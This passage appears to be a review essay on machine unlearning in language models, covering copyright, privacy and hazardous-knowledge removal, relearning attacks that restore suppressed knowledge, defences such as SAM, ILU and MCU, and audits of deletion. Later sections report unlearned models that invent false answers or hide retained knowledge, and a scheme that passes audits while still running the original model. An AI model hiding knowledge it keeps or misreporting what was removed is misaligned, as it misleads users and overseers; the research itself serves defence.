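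US courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the original, a test that no formula captures, and they allow some copying for purposes such as parody. An unlearning method cannot distinguish parody from infringement, so it will probably remove too much, too little or both. Ken Liu, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, calls approximate unlearning "certainly insufficient and likely unnecessary" for resolving copyright violations. It does not prove that the material is gone, and a company whose training counts as fair use does not need to remove anything. Bogen and colleagues, however, think courts might accept suppression as a reasonable effort if they find the tests convincing.

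The right remedy for a privacy complaint depends on the harm. If a company used someone's data without consent, removing that data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from other people's records. If the model reveals personal information, the company may need to suppress outputs instead. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 European ruling on the right to be forgotten that required Google to hide search results in EU countries without necessarily deleting the underlying information.

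### Safety

The safety uses in the survey include removing instructions for building weapons and reducing toxic language, bias and hallucination. Liu and colleagues also present unlearning as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour. That method needs examples of good answers, which developers often have to hire people to provide, while unlearning uses examples of bad answers, which are easier to collect from user reports and from testers who try to provoke harmful output. The saving is plausible, but they give no cost figures, and unlearning still requires acceptable text for the retain set.

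Their toxicity example also shows how close the two approaches can be. When asked how to get revenge on a friend, the original model suggests sharing her secrets, while the unlearned model says it cannot help with that topic, much as an ordinary safety-trained chatbot would.

Sijia Liu distinguishes unlearning from alignment more sharply in his December 2025 slides. Alignment shapes a model's answers by training it to respond as people want, while unlearning should erase the influence of the knowledge itself. He also calls for "deep" forgetting, which can't easily be reversed, and compares shallow methods to a boy who is told to take out the trash and hides it in his room.

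By that standard, the refusal in the survey's toxicity example looks like alignment. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review by a different team from Michigan State and IBM, divides methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. It puts NPO in the first group, and refusal training and RMU in the second. Sijia Liu's slides present NPO and RMU as the two state-of-the-art approaches, but by this classification RMU does not attempt the deep forgetting he asks for. Whether either method achieves it depends on how well the forgetting withstands relearning, in which the knowledge returns after a little further training.

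Bogen and colleagues doubt that hazardous knowledge has a boundary. A developer could remove the structure of the smallpox virus from the training data, but a model can also work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all high-school chemistry would be excessive. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. The danger then depends partly on what the user already knows, which changing the weights cannot control.

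Unlearning can be a useful safety tool even though these objections rule out a guarantee. Ken Liu argues that removing dangerous knowledge is more something developers want to do than something the law requires, so they can judge it as they judge other safeguards, by weighing how much it reduces the risk against its drawbacks. This argument is reasonable for a company that also uses filters and controls access to its model. It is weaker for a model with public weights, because unlearning may be one of the few protections left and an attacker can keep training the model.

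### One word for different goals

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the word "unlearning" causes confusion, and they propose two terms. Untraining removes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, and its ideal result is a model retrained without them. Unlearning removes the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent, and its ideal result is a model retrained without any example of it, including those the developer never found.

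SalUn's experiments include both untraining and unlearning. Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 is untraining, which is why the network retrained without those images still recognized most of them. When the forget set is every airplane picture, the two goals coincide. The nudity test is unlearning, because its forget set was newly generated pictures that had never been in Stable Diffusion's training data. Untraining them would leave the model unchanged.

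The distinction affects which tests make sense. Membership inference attacks suit untraining, but a model could pass such a test for every document in a forget set about pathogens and still retain knowledge of the subject from other documents. Methods can also fail when developers use them for the wrong goal. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data where methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples.

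This division resembles the survey's split between data and capabilities, but the two can classify the same work differently. Triantafillou and colleagues list Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter work under untraining, while the survey describes its aim as forgetting the content whatever the source, which would make it unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that their definition works only if removing some well-defined part of the training data would remove the behaviour. There may be no such part for knowledge that a model can derive from ordinary chemistry, so the proposal clarifies the safety goal but does not always make it measurable.

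In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to AI agents, which keep memories and use outside tools. They argue that deleting a record, suppressing an answer and changing the weights are different outcomes, and that each needs its own evidence. An agent may still find a fact in a saved conversation or a search index after its model has unlearned it.

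### Unmet requirements and actual use

Liu and colleagues name three requirements that current methods do not meet. Generality means working across different targets, datasets and models, including models that outsiders can access only through prompts. Authenticity means that the data's influence and the targeted capability are gone, and stay gone under attack. Precision means clearly defining the scope of unlearning and preserving the model's performance outside it.

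They also propose an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card", which would record the parties involved, the data to be forgotten, the evaluation results and details of the method. They mention it in one sentence and provide no template. The card would help most with the confusion over goals if it also had to state whether the developer was claiming to have removed data, removed a capability or suppressed an answer.

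The experts in Gray and Smith's summary agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning. Most relied instead on filters, which Sijia Liu and colleagues consider weaker. The experts blamed cost, the difficulty of finding all the relevant data and damage to other abilities. Unlearning facts about bioweapons, for example, might make a model worse at science in general or even at writing essays. The group was small and leaned towards the sceptics, since two of its four academics, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Liu, co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

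## Does the forgotten material stay forgotten, and can anyone tell?

Suppose a language model answered 64% of a set of biology questions correctly before unlearning and 25% afterwards, about what guessing among four options would give. The test score would be the same whether the developer had erased the knowledge from the weights or the weights still held it and the model had only stopped using it in its answers. Xu and colleagues call the second outcome behavioural suppression, and they warn that a refusal to answer does not establish removal.

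The difference matters because suppressed knowledge can return. Further training, called relearning, can bring it back, sometimes even when the training uses unrelated material. Unusual prompts or compressing the weights to save memory can also bring it back. In his slides, Sijia Liu extends his story of the boy who hides the trash in his room by adding a dog that can find the rest of the trash after sniffing one small piece.

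A model that scores higher after further training may have relearned the material, so the higher score does not prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger proposed a cleaner test in 2024, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. In this test, researchers split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearn both, retrain the model on one and question it about the other. If its score on the second part rises, it cannot have learned those facts directly from the retraining, so the weights probably still held them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues cite recovery rates above 88% for leading methods in the 2024 study.

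The image methods, l1-sparse and SalUn, are open to the same doubt. Both papers used a weak membership inference attack to check for traces of the forgotten data. Xu and colleagues note that memorization varies between examples and that membership tests can reveal traces that average accuracy misses. A stronger attack, fitted to individual images, might therefore find a few photographs that are still well memorized even when the average gap is small.

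### Preparing for the worst small change

The group's main answer to relearning is to anticipate it during unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, write the problem as a contest between a developer and an attacker who can nudge the weights:

minimize over θ: [ maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ)

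The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten well, and the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it still performs well elsewhere. The attacker picks the change δ, of total size at most ρ, that most undoes the forgetting. The developer looks for weights θ whose forget loss is still low after that change.

Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical for a large model. Over a very small distance, though, the loss surface is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change is a step of length ρ directly uphill. The bracketed term then becomes approximately

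ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂

where the second term is the steepness of the surface multiplied by the length of the step. Take two sets of weights that both have a forget loss of 0.10, one on a slope of steepness 5 and the other on a slope of steepness 0.5. Ordinary unlearning has no reason to prefer either. With ρ at 0.01, the worst-case losses are 0.150 and 0.105, so the new objective favours the flatter spot, where small changes to the weights do little to bring the knowledge back.

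This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help networks perform better on new data. At each step, the algorithm temporarily moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the original weights together with the usual retain gradient.

The attacker in the formula is very weak. Fan, Jia and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, which is a change of about one ten-millionth per weight if spread evenly over seven billion weights. Real fine-tuning probably moves the weights much further, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

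The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and the biology questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. The baselines were NPO, RMU and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The forgetting score is one minus accuracy on the WMDP questions, so random guessing would score 0.75, and the original model scores about 0.36. The middle columns of the table show the score after one pass of relearning on 20, 40 or 60 forget-set examples, and the last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

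| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GradDiff | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| RMU + SAM | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

SAM slows relearning. After relearning on 20 examples, NPO with SAM keeps almost nine tenths of its forgetting, while plain NPO keeps little more than half. After 60 examples, NPO with SAM keeps only about a quarter, and plain NPO keeps almost none. The group also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss surface, including averaging the loss over random nudges and averaging the weights from several points in training. All four helped, but SAM matched or beat them in every setting.

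The last column shows a loss of general knowledge that comes from the base method. The original Zephyr model scores about 0.58 on MMLU, and NPO lowers that by about 14 points with or without SAM. RMU causes almost no loss, but SAM helps it least. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute SAM's smaller benefit to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them.

The gains were smaller on MUSE, the copyright benchmark. Its news model, a version of LLaMA-2 7B trained on BBC articles, scores 58.29 for reproducing the articles word for word. NPO cuts this to zero, with or without SAM. Relearning brings the score back up to 56.57 with NPO alone and 51.47 with SAM. On the Harry Potter books, the score also falls to zero, from 99.56, then climbs to 67.52 with NPO alone and 58.38 with SAM. Fan, Jia and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, but even with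 SAM, relearning restores more than half of the original score on both datasets.

SAM did better against prompts written to draw out the forgotten material. On WMDP, NPO lost much of its forgetting under these prompts, while NPO with SAM lost none. The researchers found that plain NPO had hardly changed the model's predictions for the first few words of an answer, and that smoothing corrected this.

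### Surviving ordinary fine-tuning

Unlearning can fail even when nobody attacks the model. Companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, and *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can accidentally undo unlearning. The paper also appeared at ICML 2025, and three of its authors besides Liu work at IBM Research.

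Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to whatever unlearning objective the developer is already using:

ℓ_u(θ) + λ [ slope of ℓ(w · θ; D) in w, at w = 1 ]²

Here ℓ_u is the ordinary unlearning objective, with its forget and retain parts, and D is a dataset for some unrelated task. The factor w multiplies the model's outputs and stays at 1, so it doesn't change them. The penalty is large when a small change in w would noticeably change the loss on D. A small penalty suggests that training on D would change the model less. The penalty checks only one direction of change out of billions, so this argument is loose, and the claim depends on the experiments.

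They do so fairly well. The group unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B-beta, using grade-school mathematics problems as D, then fine-tuned the model separately on six tasks such as classifying news and judging film reviews. Without ILU, RMU's forgetting score fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.42 across the tasks and three points during fine-tuning, close to the original model's 0.37. With ILU, the average was 0.65. Accuracy on the new tasks was nearly the same with ILU (82.32%) as without it (82.43%). ILU helped NPO less, raising its score from 0.47 to 0.56.

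ILU's training used only one of the six tasks, so the protection generalizes. Using three datasets for D didn't help further. Using the forget set as D worked less well than using the mathematics problems, probably because the penalty then counteracts the forgetting.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the directions in which the models' weights moved. During fine-tuning, the NPO model's weights moved partly back against its unlearning direction (a cosine of −0.41, where −1 is directly opposite), while the ILU model's moved almost at right angles to its own (0.09). They also treat movement along the ordinary fine-tuning direction as a sign that forgetting is weakening, and by that measure ILU did worse than NPO (0.36 against 0.16). These comparisons therefore support ILU less clearly than the scores do.

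ILU also takes less time than the strongest competing method, TAR, which simulates tampering during training. On LLaMA-3-8B, both had an average score of 0.70, but ILU took about two hours and TAR took about 124. Plain NPO scored 0.61 in a quarter of an hour.

SAM withstood deliberate relearning on 60 forget-set examples better than ILU did. Scores fell from 0.66 to 0.60 for RMU with SAM, from 0.68 to 0.54 for RMU with ILU, and from 0.68 to 0.36 for RMU alone. Fan, Jia and colleagues report 0.40 for RMU with SAM with the same model, benchmark and number of examples, which is hard to reconcile with 0.60. For NPO with SAM, the two papers report 0.54 and 0.45. Different training settings probably explain the gaps, but a defence is hard to rely on when its measured strength varies this much within one research group.

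### Noisier training

SAM and ILU both change what the model is trained to do. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, keeps the objective but changes the optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates. Liu lists the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab itself as his second affiliation on this paper.

Most unlearning uses Adam, an optimizer that follows the gradient. The group compared it with cruder optimizers, including a zeroth-order one that estimates the downhill direction by comparing the loss at random nearby points instead of computing the gradient. This is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the average loss over small random changes to the model's weights, so it smooths the loss surface much as SAM does.

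After 100 steps of relearning on MUSE's Harry Potter material, the zeroth-order models had recovered the least, with both NPO and GradDiff. However, they had forgotten less to begin with and did worst on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. The group therefore alternates Adam with the zeroth-order optimizer, and reports that this hybrid forgets well and resists both relearning and 4-bit compression better than SAM. The hybrid gives up some durability, though, since the pure zeroth-order version still overtook it on WMDP when relearning went on for longer.

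### A harder test from outside

Xiao, Xu and colleagues, who work at universities in China and at Alibaba, tested SAM on Llama-3.1-8B with the divided forget set and much longer relearning. On cybersecurity questions, adding SAM to NPO made no useful difference. The original model scored 57.6% on the held-out part. After unlearning and relearning, NPO scored 57.1% and NPO with SAM scored 57.7%. On biology questions, SAM lowered the relearned score from 66.7% to 61.9%, which is 2.1 points below the original model's 64.0%.

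SAM did much better when combined with two stronger methods, MLP Breaking and CIR. Together they held the cybersecurity score to 28.5% after relearning, lower than the 31.6% for the method that Xiao, Xu and colleagues propose. On biology, adding SAM to the same pair made less difference. Relearning raised the score by 5.5 points with SAM and 7.6 without, but the model with SAM started from a higher score and ended slightly higher, at 31.4% compared with 29.7%. The researchers call SAM's benefits inconsistent, which fits their results.

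They also suggest why forgetting is so fragile. When a model reads the forget set, most of the variation in its internal activity lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. Unlearning mainly changes activity along those directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change, because almost any related text pushes the model back the same way. Changes along the minor directions are more specific to individual texts, and relearning reverses them more slowly.

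Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before it computes the forget loss, which pushes the forgetting into the minor ones. On biology, MCU with MLP Breaking and CIR scored 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after relearning, while MMLU fell from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is much closer to durable forgetting than anything in the ICML papers, though the tests differ. The biology set has only 144 questions, and the researchers held out a fifth of them, so one question is worth about three points. They did not test MCU against adversarial prompts or compression.

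### What the answers give away

Unlearning can leave traces even when the knowledge stays gone. In the group's *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), Chen, Pal and colleagues look for these traces in a model's outputs. Liu's slides list the result as a new vulnerability, because someone can infer from the model's behavior what a developer removed. This could reveal that a person had asked for deletion, or show an attacker where to look for hazardous knowledge.

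The traces are sometimes easy to see. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, a paper for the ACL language-technology conference, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models open-ended questions about WMDP biology. They count an answer as dishonest if it invents a substitute for the forgotten fact, or if the model first declines but answers when asked again. A model unlearned with RMU declined only 1.36% of the questions, slightly fewer than the original model's 1.85%. It often made up an answer instead, such as a false description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it caused heart problems. None of the nine methods they tested met their standard.

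One model trained to say "I don't know" declined often but still picked the right answer on multiple-choice questions, so the training had masked the knowledge. Models unlearned by gradient ascent seemed to admit ignorance by choosing an added fifth option, "I don't know". The researchers replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and the models kept choosing it. When the researchers shuffled the options, the preference fell to about chance.

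The group's remedy, ReVa, moves the model's internal activity on forgotten topics towards the pattern it shows when it declines to answer. Applied after RMU, ReVa raised the share of questions declined to 60.86%. When asked twice, the model declined 45.42% of questions both times. Refusals are better for users than invented medical facts. It is less clear whether they are honest, because a trained refusal looks the same whether or not the knowledge is gone, and Gu and colleagues did not study relearning in depth. Consistent refusals on one narrow subject would also make the removal easier to detect.

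Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also leak forgotten material in those steps. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, written for the EMNLP conference, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning has to cover the steps as well as the final answer. According to Liu's slides, the steps can contain sensitive information even when the answer looks safe, and unlearning may also damage the model's ability to reason. A test that scores only final answers would miss both problems. A later paper, *REDaCT* (2026), also requires removing the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the answer, and it counts indirect reconstruction of the forgotten facts as a leak to prevent.

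### Evidence for the person who asked

A person who asks a company to delete their data usually has to take its word that the model has forgotten it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that the company should be able to show evidence. It would measure how much less probability the unlearned model assigns to each text than the original model did. A large drop for the deleted data and a small drop for everything else would serve as that evidence.

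They scored eleven methods on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, against four criteria: this kind of evidence, forgetting, retained performance, and whether an outsider could spot abnormal answers about the deleted data. No method passed all four. Ten failed on retained performance, including NPO, which passed the other three. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO from Liu's group, provided the evidence but only partly passed on forgetting and on hiding the deletion. Only four methods fully hid the deletion from outsiders, which fits the group's finding about traces.

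The proposed audit measures a change in behaviour, so a model that merely suppresses the data could pass. For example, Tiwary and colleagues' own remedy first trains the model directly on the audit measure, which widens the gap by design. At run time, the original model, which has not unlearned anything, drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts that the audit would flag. This improves the scores, but the company would still be running a model trained on the deleted data, with a filter on its answers.
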